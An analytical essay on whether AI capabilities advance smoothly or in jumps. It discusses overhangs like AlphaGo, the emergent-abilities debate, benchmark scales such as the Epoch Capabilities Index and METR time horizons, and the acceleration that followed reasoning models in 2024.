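An overhang is a stock of available but unused resources or ideas that allows fast catch-up once somebody uses it. Computer chess had one. A modern chess program running on a 100 MHz computer from 1994 would have played at Garry Kasparov's level, according to a study that Thompson and colleagues cite. Desktop computers were therefore powerful enough to beat the world champion several years before IBM's Deep Blue did so with a supercomputer, but they lacked the software.

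In Go, the unused resource was mainly money and what it buys. Graphics chips, neural networks and tree search all existed before AlphaGo, as Yudkowsky's remark about innovation implies, but no large company had combined them for Go. Christiano attributed the speed of progress to how little people had invested in playing better Go. Brundage added that if DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later, with the same algorithms and correspondingly better hardware, Go programs might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one leap.

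The size of such a jump depends on the ratio of a newcomer's budget to what the field already spends. AlphaGo used 1,202 CPUs, about 38 times Crazy Stone's 32, not counting its GPUs. Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power used by Go programs had been doubling every year, so this was more than five years' growth at once. Many narrow tasks are still where Go was in 2014, with a benchmark, a few academics working on them and little funding, so a sudden record on one of them should not be surprising.

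The same jump is much harder to repeat where spending is already huge. With compute doubling every nine months, the trillion-dollar secret programme from the debate over Sempere's estimate would have been about ten years ahead of the \$100 million projects of 2020. Its lead would fall to five years if the ordinary leading project cost \$10 billion, and to two and a half years if it cost \$100 billion. Today's largest AI companies already spend heavily, and their room to outspend the trend shrinks as they grow. Further progress also becomes steeply more expensive, because each step in performance takes a multiple of the previous compute.

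AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that if adding hardware were a cheap way to get much better AI, developers would already be doing it by the time AI neared human level. A jump would therefore require this opportunity to appear suddenly, for instance because of a new algorithm.

That exception is large, because a company near the limit of its total budget can still have spent almost nothing on one technique, and can then multiply its spending on that technique a hundredfold without raising more money. Overhangs inside a company are also hard for outsiders to see, and people disagree about whether OpenAI had one before its 2026 gains.

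AI Impacts would give more weight to AlphaGo's successors if people had been trying hard to improve the same measure beforehand. That condition is fair to apply to AlphaZero, a later program that learned several games with one system, because it's unclear whether anyone had worked much on that. Go meets the condition only in part, because the programmers who had worked on the game for decades did so as individuals and small groups. Issawiki asks whether the jump would have happened at all if strong Go programs had been worth a lot of money, and how good DeepMind's discarded designs were. If those designs were a series of slightly weaker prototypes, progress was fairly smooth inside the company and looked sudden only from outside.

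### A jump for whoever has to live with it

A sudden gain in capability matters even when a larger budget explains it. AlphaGo was on trend per processor, but Lee Sedol still lost to it. If a government or company produced a dangerous AI system by spending a hundred times more than anyone expected, the people affected would have just as little time to prepare as if someone had found a new algorithm.

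I think the reply is right about the harm, but the cause still matters because it determines what would have given warning. In 2014 a forecaster could have asked what would happen if a company spent a thousand times more on Go than anyone had. At 100 points per doubling, the gain would have been at most about 1,000 points, or a little over four stones, on top of the usual gain of one stone a year. AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone was 5.3 stones. The estimate would have been slightly low, but nobody who had made it would have called the result impossible. Game AI experts who met about a year before the match agreed that a concerted effort by a company like Google could speed up progress.

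The forecaster could not have known that the money was already being spent. DeepMind played Fan Hui in private in October 2015 and published the result in late January 2016, about six weeks before the match with Lee. A trend adjusted for inputs can give warning only when the inputs are public. When they aren't, it is safer to estimate how much somebody could spend and prepare for the jump that spending would produce.

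## Scores that jump while ability rises smoothly

Go ratings come from wins and losses against many opponents, so a slightly stronger program gets a slightly higher rating. But many tests for language models give a mark for a fully correct answer and nothing for an answer with one mistake. A score like that can jump in a year when the budget grew and the method and the model's skill improved, all at their usual pace.

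### Twenty steps, all of them right

Suppose a problem requires 20 correct steps and the grader checks only the final answer. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it solves the problem with probability $p^{20}$.

| Accuracy per step | Average steps right, out of 20 | Chance of full marks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
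| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

The model in the last row gets about four more steps right than the model in the first, but its chance of full marks is about 70 times higher. A short test can make the gap look even larger. With 50 problems, a model at 80% per step has a 56% chance of solving none of them, in which case a chart of the results would show it with no ability.

A pass mark can do the same to a whole benchmark. In the earlier example, systems with underlying marks of 44, 47, 49 and 51 faced a pass mark of 50, and only the last one passed. A system's marks also vary from question to question, though, and *From Approximation to Emergence* allows for this by having the benchmark report

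$$A_s = \mathbb{P}\{Z_s > \tau\},$$

the share of cases in which the underlying score $Z_s$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$. If the four marks are averages and scores vary little around them, with a standard deviation of 1, the models pass 0%, 0.1%, 16% and 84% of the questions. If the standard deviation is 10, they pass 27%, 38%, 46% and 54%. The models improve equally in both cases. A benchmark full of near-identical questions will tend to jump, and a varied one will tend to climb.

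### Emergent abilities and the mirage

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks that small language models failed and large ones suddenly managed. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Their charts plot scores against model size rather than date, but developers were building much larger models every year, so scores that jump with size would soon jump over time too.

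Wei and colleagues gave arithmetic as one example. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition and similar sums until the model had 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA did so until it had 68 billion. Another example was Word in Context, a test of what a word means in a particular sentence. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same broad design with 540 billion parameters, and it did better than guessing. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from small models, and that more might appear.

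In 2023 three researchers at Stanford answered them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, started from the fact that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as the model grows. Write the loss per token (a token is a word or a piece of one) as $(N/c)^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, $c$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is negative. The probability of getting one token right is then $\exp(-(N/c)^{\alpha})$, and the probability of getting a whole answer of $L$ tokens right is about

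$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx \exp\!\left(-L\,(N/c)^{\alpha}\right).$$

On a logarithmic axis of model size, this curve has the same S shape for every $L$, and a longer answer only shifts it to the right. If the loss halves each time the model grows fourfold ($\alpha=-0.5$), reaching a given accuracy on a 20-token answer takes a model 400 times as large as reaching it on a one-token answer. Over the range of sizes that a company has trained, accuracy may be near its maximum on the short answer while it is still near zero on the long one.

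Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The models seemed to acquire the skill abruptly when scored by exact match. When the researchers scored the same outputs by how many tokens needed changing to correct them, performance improved steadily with size. They also added more test questions and found that even the small models solved some of the problems, at rates above chance.

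"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that supplied many of the original examples of emergent abilities. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice rule that gives credit only if the model ranks the right option highest. When the researchers rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which takes account of how much probability the model put on the right option, its jumps disappeared. They also made small image networks appear to gain an ability suddenly, by counting a reconstructed picture as a success only if its error fell below a chosen cut-off.

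The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two rules. If nine in ten did, emergent abilities would be about as common under them as under the other rules. The rescoring experiments are stronger evidence because they keep the model's answers fixed and change only the scoring rule. They cover few model families, though, because outsiders could not query PaLM and some of the others. Schaeffer and colleagues also say that language models may still have real emergent abilities.

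Part of the abruptness came from gaps between models. PaLM came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and three points that far apart show little about the shape of the curve between them. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), researchers tested many copies of each model saved during training. Scores on tasks that had seemed to show breakthroughs when only the final copies were compared mostly rose smoothly during training.

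### When only the whole answer counts

Wei and colleagues had seen much of this themselves. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss was already improving in small models that still scored no better than guessing. They warned that exact-match scoring can make small, compounding gains look like emergence. The two sides agreed on much of the data and disagreed mainly about which score deserves attention.

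Wei defended the sharp scores in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no more useful than any other wrong answer. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) makes a related point about long chains of reasoning, where one error can throw off every later step. An athlete's jumping height rises gradually with training, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply, and that chance is what matters to someone who has to get over the hurdle. Likewise, a computer intrusion that needs 20 successful steps does little damage if it usually fails at the ninth.

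This reply is right about what matters to users, but it leaves open whether anyone could have predicted the jump. In the 20-step example, a forecaster who knew that per-step accuracy had risen from 80% to 95%, and expected 99% next, would forecast an 82% rate of full marks, however flat the early scores had been. The forecast needs a good estimate of per-step accuracy, since expecting 97% gives only 54%. It also needs somebody to have identified the steps, and Windows on Theory points out that people often can't break a task into simpler, predictable parts until someone has solved it.

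Wei's challenge to the mirage view was therefore about prediction. As of 2023, Wei had seen no substantial evidence that a smooth measure on small models could forecast when a large one would start to get whole answers right. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a similar complaint in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, saying that the Stanford work doesn't explain how to tell which scores will rise abruptly, or when.

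### Jumps that a finer score doesn't remove

Wei also showed a case where changing the measure did not smooth out the jump. On a task of transliterating text from the phonetic alphabet, the loss itself had a large kink. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found something similar across models of different sizes. Some abilities improved sharply once a model's pretraining loss, its error at predicting unseen text, fell below a certain level, even under continuous scores.

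The most informative experiments since then concern the role of chance in training. Developers usually train one model at each size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* describes small networks trained from hundreds of random starting points at each size and tested on sums longer than any in their training. The split into good and bad performers mentioned earlier remained even when the networks were scored by the loss on the worst token in each answer instead of by exact match.

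The researchers then tested a real language model, Qwen2.5, with half a billion parameters. They scrambled its final layers in 80 different ways and retrained each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format. At 10%, some copies still scored near zero, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored about 25% or higher. A model three times the size learned the format reliably when questions made up 10% of the mix.

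As the networks grew, the share of copies that learned the skill rose gradually, even though each copy either had the skill or lacked it. A company that trains one very large model gets only one such copy, so the public would see a real jump, and a forecast made in advance could give only its probability. The addition task also had a true minimum size, since no single-layer network managed the longer sums. However, these were small models learning simple skills, and learning an answer format is a long way from learning to do research.

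*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports breaks during training that occur simultaneously in several continuous measures of a model's output, such as word length and vocabulary. A pass mark could not have produced these breaks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how neural networks work, treats it as an open question which of the remaining jumps reflect a change inside the model.

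### One scale from many tests

A forecaster who distrusts any single score can combine many. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with item response theory, a method that examiners developed to put pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the version behind the index:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

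Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which measures how sharply it separates models with capability near $D_b$. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Benchmarks with near-identical questions have steeper slopes than those with varied questions.

The method can compare models that never took the same test. In a small example with two benchmarks, the difficulty of the easy one is fixed at 0 and both have a slope of 1.

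| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | – | 1 |
| B | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| C | – | 27% | 3 |

Model B took both tests, so its scores link them. Its 88% on the easy test puts it 2 units above that test, and its 12% on the hard test puts it 2 units below that one, so the hard test has a difficulty of 4. Model C scored 27% on the hard test, which puts it 1 unit below that difficulty. C is therefore 2 units better than A, and the formula predicts that it would score 95% on the easy test.

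These estimates depend on the slope. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, the same scores would put its difficulty at 3 and model C's ability at 2.5, and C's lead over A would shrink from 2 units to 1.5. Ho and colleagues estimate the slopes together with the abilities and difficulties, using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores a full table would hold. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. On their original scale, GPT-4's ability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65, and the published index uses larger numbers for convenience.

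The researchers accept that a single number can't capture everything a model does. Anthropic's models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, and some of Google's did the reverse. This matters for trends as well as rankings. People write new benchmarks to tell current models apart, and if these favor what the newest models do best, the index rises faster than overall ability. This could explain some of the index's faster rise since 2024.

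### Scales without equal intervals

A scale has equal intervals if one unit means the same amount everywhere on it, as a degree of temperature does. In 2026 critics of AI measurement argued that no measure of AI ability has this property. The ECI spaces its models according to the logistic curve $\sigma$, so a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts the same as a rise from 50% to 73%. No experiment established that these two gains are equal, and another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and keep the models in almost the same order, but space them differently.

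METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale with more natural units. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Even in these units, the size of a jump depends on how the horizon relates to ability. METR's estimates were 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. If ability grows in proportion to the horizon, this single version update added more ability than all earlier progress in AI. On a logarithmic scale, the update is 1.3 doublings, compared with about six between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Opus 4.5.

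The logarithmic version is easier to believe because people seem to take exponentially longer as a task gets harder for them. Steady progress through harder tasks would then appear as exponential growth in minutes. Even so, nobody has shown that each doubling is an equal gain in ability.

The ECI and the time horizon tell much the same story on different axes. Ho and colleagues found that

$$\text{horizon in minutes} \approx e^{\,3.69\,C_m - 4.58}$$

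fits the models that have both numbers fairly well ($R^2 = 0.85$). In their data the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, which on this formula multiplies the horizon by 7.6 every year. Someone who sees the index would describe steady progress, and someone who sees the minutes would describe an explosion.

Some findings hold under any smooth stretching of the axis. If a score $y$ becomes $g(y)$, its rate of change is multiplied by $g'(y)$. This factor is the same just before and just after a sharp bend, so a rate that suddenly triples on one scale triples on all of them. Real records are sparse and noisy, though, and a change in rates averaged over several years can depend on the scale. The time others need to catch up with a leader doesn't. Nobody built a ship longer than the Great Eastern for 41 years, and that gap is the same on any scale of length. But such a gap can only be measured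 too late to serve as a warning.

The size of a jump in years of progress varies, which is why AlexNet's came out at three, four or six years. A nonlinear axis can also make steady improvement look like a sudden jump.

### From three minutes to thirty

Time horizons seem to have such a bend. METR assembled 228 software tasks and, for most of them, timed engineers doing the work. For 29% it had to rely on an expert's figure. It then fitted a curve in which the odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer. In the simpler variant that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, took as their starting point, model $j$ completes a task of human length $t$ with probability $p_j(t)$, where

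$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta\log_2 t .$$

This is item response theory with the logarithm of human time used as the measure of difficulty. The horizon is the value of $t$ that makes the right-hand side zero.

The two statisticians, at Berkeley, asked whether human time tracks difficulty for AI. They replaced $\log_2 t$ with a flexible curve $f(\log_2 t)$ fitted to the results of 26 models. The curve rose in a nearly straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. Tasks that take an engineer 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 3. A small gain in ability therefore moves a model's horizon across the whole band, and going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. On groups of tasks held back from the fitting, the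 flexible curve predicted success better than the straight line by all 12 of their measures.

The correction mostly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart as a whole. Oddly, when they plotted the models' estimated abilities, $\alpha_j$, instead of their horizons, the rescaled result almost matched METR's published series ($R^2=0.996$). METR's straight line had apparently smoothed over the flat stretch, so its chart is a good record of ability on these tasks but a less good one of horizons in minutes.

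The curve may not stay straight beyond the present tasks, which go up to about 30 hours. If tasks of one to four weeks were about equally hard for AI, a routine improvement would raise the horizon from a week to a month, and the press would call it a breakthrough. Horizons also depend on who does the timing and on the choice of tasks, as *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) emphasises for mathematical puzzles.

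Office work is an extreme case of a small gain looking like a large one. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to rate what 41 language models produced for more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of occupations. They counted a success if a manager would accept the work without edits. Making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points from an average of 60%. Between the spring of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models went from about 60% to 70% on tasks of an hour and a half. Because success falls so slowly as tasks get longer, the same progress on the fitted curve is a roughly fortyfold rise in the length of task that models complete successfully 60% of the time.

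### Leaps that an average hides

If AI's success rate fell steeply with task length, each new model would suddenly master a band of slightly longer tasks, and workers who do those tasks would see AI go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern "crashing waves" and found little sign of it. The curve they measured was flat, and success rose by a similar amount on short and long tasks, a pattern they call a "rising tide." This is good evidence against AI suddenly becoming able to do whole categories of office work.

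The survey is weaker evidence about any single task. If AI went overnight from always failing to always succeeding at each of 100 tasks, with the dates spread evenly over a year, the average success rate would climb by one point every three or four days, and a chart of it would show a gentle slope all year. If the dates were unrelated to how long the tasks take people, the curve of success against task length would be flat too. In the survey, only five of the 41 models attempted each example of a task, and each task had at most two examples, so the data can't show whether AI learned a particular task gradually or all at once.

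In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) found that a single model can make sudden gains during training while its average loss falls smoothly, which people usually take as a sign of gradual learning. They tracked the loss on each training example separately and grouped the examples whose losses dropped at the same time. In a small model learning to add three-digit numbers, the groups corresponded to the positions of the digits. The researchers then split each example's loss further, by the direction in which the model's parameters were moving, and found another group made up of sums that require carrying a digit. The model had learned to carry in a separate breakthrough that was not visible in the average loss.

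An index of general ability averages so many skills that a jump in one barely moves it. Suppose an index simply averaged 40 benchmarks, each covering ten skills. A skill that went from 5% to 95% between two models would raise the index by less than a quarter of a point out of 100. If that skill were finding security flaws in software, a defender watching the index would have no reason to suspect a change.

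## The shift to reasoning models since 2024

An index that averages many skills can hide a jump in one of them, but it suits a change of method that raises most of them together, as the shift to reasoning models did. Researchers have measured this shift better than any earlier crossover in AI. Epoch AI could compare 13 record-setting reasoning models with 10 record-setting non-reasoning models on one scale, while ImageNet had only two results before AlexNet.

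### What developers changed

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large amount of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. Until 2024, the leading models usually began answering immediately, although people had noticed that asking them to write out the steps first gave better results.

To make a reasoning model, developers take a pretrained model and set it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as doing sums or writing programs that must pass a test. The model writes out many attempts at each problem, and training makes it more likely to use the kind of reasoning that led to right answers. This is reinforcement learning, which DeepMind also used to improve AlphaGo by having it play itself. The resulting models write out much more reasoning before they answer, so they use more compute on every question.

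OpenAI released the first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI warns that the label "reasoning model" covers several changes that came within a few months of one another: heavier reinforcement learning, more compute per answer, and written-out reasoning. The data can show that progress changed around then, but not how much each of them contributed.

### Eight curves and four measures

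In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index it built from several mathematics tests, and another built from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each series. The slowest-growing was a single straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola, the kind of curve that predicted infinitely large warships by 1869. In between came a line with one bend at a date chosen by the computer, and several curves that steepen smoothly. The remaining candidate drew separate lines for reasoning models and for all others. It is the earlier equation for an interrupted series, with the type of model in place of the date:

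$$y_m = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t_m + \big(\beta_2 + \beta_3 (t_m - T)\big) R_m .$$

Here $y_m$ is the score of model $m$, $t_m$ is its release date, and $R_m$ is 1 for a reasoning model and 0 otherwise. $T$ is the day of the first release, and $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ are the jump in level and the change in slope, as before.

A flexible curve will always fit old data well, so Epoch AI judged the candidate curves by how well they predicted later data. For the ECI, the researchers fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024, measured its error on the models that followed, then added one more model and repeated the process. They decided in advance that the main test would be the error over the next six months. They also prepared the data in four different ways, since companies that release models more often can seem to be progressing faster, and checked whether dropping one model or a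 short stretch of data changed which curve predicted best.

The two-line curve, in which reasoning models start higher and improve two to three times as fast, did best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. A single straight line did best on WeirdML.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the winning two-line curve. On any one measure, several of the smoothly steepening curves, which contain no break, did about as well. The two-line curve also relies on information that no forecaster had in the summer of 2024. It uses a label to identify which models belong on the faster line, and the researchers chose that label after they knew it mattered.

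### How large the jump was

Epoch AI obtained the slopes of 14 and 6 ECI points a year in September 2026 by refitting the two lines to newer data. On the day o1-preview and o1-mini came out, the upper line is at 137.3 and the lower one at about 132.6. In the notation above, $\beta_1$ is 6.4 points a year, $\beta_2$ is 4.7 points and $\beta_3$ is 7.8 points a year. The jump therefore equals $4.7/6.4 = 0.73$ years, or about nine months, of progress at the old rate.

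AI Impacts' rules, which use records instead of fitted lines, give a larger discontinuity. Before September 2024 the record was 130.0, held by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4 had scored 126.2 fifteen months earlier, so the record had risen by 3.0 points a year. The better of the two new models, o1-mini, scored 136.6, a gain equal to 2.2 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the 0.2 years since the previous record leaves a discontinuity of two years. By either method, the discontinuity is well short of ten years.

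Non-reasoning models took five and a half months to pass o1-mini's score. GPT-4.5 was the first to do so, in February 2025. By then OpenAI's full o1 model was another five points ahead.

All of these figures are uncertain by several points. The 90% prediction intervals around the two lines in mid-September 2024, 133.3 to 140.6 and 127.4 to 137.8, overlap.

### Why the estimates of the speed-up differ

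In an earlier analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. It dated the change to 8 April 2024, five months before anyone could use a reasoning model.

| Analysis | Old pace | New pace | What divides old from new | Jump allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data to December 2025 | 8.3 | 15.5 | A date, 8 April 2024 | No |
| Data to August 2026 | 6 | 14 | The type of model | Yes |

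Much of the disagreement over the date comes from the shape of the fitted curve. The earlier analysis required its two lines to meet ($\beta_2 = 0$), so a jump could show up only as a bend that began too early. In the later fit, the two lines are 4.7 points apart in September 2024, and the gap shrinks by 7.8 points for each year before that, so they cross $4.7/7.8 = 0.6$ years earlier, in February 2024. Fitting a bend to those two lines would date the change to the first half of 2024 even if nothing had happened then.

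The earlier analysis also included models from before 2023, when the best scores were rising fast. Google's GLaM, from December 2021, scored 109, and GPT-4 scored 126 fifteen months later. Including the pre-2023 models helps explain why the old pace comes out at 8 points instead of 6. However, the scores of the oldest models are very uncertain, and Epoch AI says leaving the pre-2023 models out wouldn't change its conclusions much.

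But the shape of the curve may not be the whole explanation. Between March 2023 and April 2024, the best score among non-reasoning models rose by only 1.4 points. Over the next ten and a half months, up to GPT-4.5, it rose by 10 points, or about 11 a year. The slope of 6 points a year is an average of a nearly flat year and a fast one, and during the fast one non-reasoning models improved almost as quickly as reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that companies were putting more effort into reinforcement learning in general at the time, which may have helped non-reasoning models.

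This weakens the case that visible reasoning caused the whole speed-up. It does less to weaken the case that there was a speed-up, since the ECI record has risen at the faster pace for more than two years. Whether that pace is new depends on the starting point. The record rose by about 13 points a year from GLaM to GPT-4, so if we start in 2021, the period since 2024 could look like a return to the earlier pace after a slow year.

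### METR's doubling times

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that this growth might have sped up in 2024. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and estimated the pace again.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
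| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR didn't run the new tasks on models from before 2023, so the figure for 2019 onwards uses those models' old results. A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 a year, and one of 89 days multiplies it by 17. Each row's period includes the periods of the rows below it, so the pace before 2024 must have been slower than the pace in the top row. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated the doubling time before 2024 at about 210 days.

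METR's estimates depend on the choice of tasks. With the new set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes a trend line fitted to them steeper. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The pace of growth is still more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

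The time horizon does not show the jump that the ECI shows in September 2024. On METR's old tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 19 minutes in June 2024, and o1-preview had one of 22 minutes in September. That is a quarter of a doubling, compared with about 0.4 expected from the trend of one doubling every seven months. A new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still without reasoning training, reached 30 minutes in October, and o1 reached 39 in December. Reasoning models gained a clear lead on this measure only in 2025.

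### Both series in late 2026

Models have been outgrowing the tasks METR uses to measure their time horizon, the length of task they complete 50% of the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's data as of October 2026, which put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Between Opus 4.5, in November 2025, and Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the length of task completed 80% of the time grew from 49 to 70 minutes, far less than the 50% horizon did. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the old series stops in May 2026.

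METR has since replaced its earlier series with one that uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new series in November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially.

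The ECI has no such ceiling yet. Extended to mid-November 2026, the line for reasoning models reaches 168.0, and Epoch AI put the 90% interval for the next record at 164.5 to 174.1. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. That score is about five months ahead of the reasoning-model line, which was already more than twice as steep as the old one. One model at the edge of an interval is weak evidence, but its score is consistent with the speed-up at Anthropic that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined.

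### Will the curve flatten?

By contrast, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argues that the apparent exponential is a series of S-curves, and that it will level off unless somebody finds another breakthrough as big as reasoning. On this account, the gains from larger models and more data were running out by 2024, and the gains from reasoning hid the slowdown.

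Their model treats the time horizon $h$ of a model released on date $d$ as a product:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\,k\big).$$

The curve $b$ stands for the ability of the underlying model and $r$ for the contribution of reasoning. Both are S-curves, $k$ is 1 for models that reason and 0 for the rest, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set the scale. The curves multiply, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms, though people often call this kind of account a sum of S-curves.

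The researchers fitted this to the 15 record-setting models that METR had measured up to November 2025. In the fit, underlying ability grows fastest in November 2024 and reasoning grows fastest in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026, then flattens.

They also fitted one simple S-curve to the horizons, with its fastest growth on 6 June 2025, but that version has already failed. An S-curve of this type is at half its ceiling when it is growing fastest. The record-setting models on either side of that date were o3, with 91 minutes, and Grok 4, with 110, so the ceiling must have been between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in their data and had a horizon of 4.8 hours on the same tasks. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours, and even the bottom of its interval is above the ceiling, though METR measured it on the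 newer tasks.

Part of the error comes from how they scored the fit. They minimised squared errors in minutes, whereas METR works with logarithms. An estimate twice too high for GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 5 minutes, therefore adds 29 to the total squared error, while an estimate only 10% too high for a model with a 162-minute horizon adds 262. As a result, the last few models almost entirely determine the shape of the curve. METR also objects to S-curves more generally, because the early part of one looks just like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data can move the ceiling enormously.

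The two-curve model is harder to judge. Its forecast matched METR's trend for the first half of 2026, so only data since July can distinguish the two. Since then, the ECI record has risen above its trend line, and METR's new series shows no sign of a plateau on tasks that a computer can mark. This is evidence against the model's forecast, though five months is a short test, and METR's old tasks can't measure horizons this long.

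The model also has trouble with the speed-up itself. Write $\sigma$ for a standard S-curve. The growth rate of $\sigma$ on a logarithmic scale is

$$\frac{d}{dx}\log\sigma(x) = 1-\sigma(x),$$

which only ever falls as $x$ increases. Multiply any number of such curves together and the growth rate of the product can only fall as well. So a pure product of S-curves could never have given shorter doubling times after 2024. The fitted version manages it through the extra term for reasoning, which the researchers switch on for the new models.

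Ge and colleagues don't claim to have a rigorous forecast. They accept that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, and they regard continued exponential growth as plausible. Their broader claim, that growth stops when breakthroughs stop, is difficult to refute because a defender can count any later gain as a new S-curve. The claim would be more useful if they defined in advance what counts as a breakthrough.

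*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicts a slowdown based on a mechanism that outsiders can at least partly check. Reinforcement learning began as a small share of training compute, so companies could scale it up much faster than their total budgets. Go programs had the same kind of overhang before AlphaGo. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total budget, and the post predicts that the doubling time will return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. There was little sign of that by November 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

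### Fields where answers are hard to check

The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. As Epoch AI points out, companies have worked hard on these fields, and a computer can check the answers automatically, as reinforcement learning requires. There is no quick test for a legal strategy or a choice of research topic.

The ECI is broader, but it can't settle the matter. Benchmarks need a marking scheme, so any index built from them will include many questions with clear right answers, where this training should help most. A jump in the index is therefore weaker evidence about work without an answer key than its name suggests.

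WeirdML scores didn't start rising faster after reasoning models appeared, even though the benchmark consists of code that a computer can mark. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. If so, the gains depend on how closely a task resembles the training as well as on whether a computer can mark it. Alternatively, the series may be too short to reveal a break, since it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

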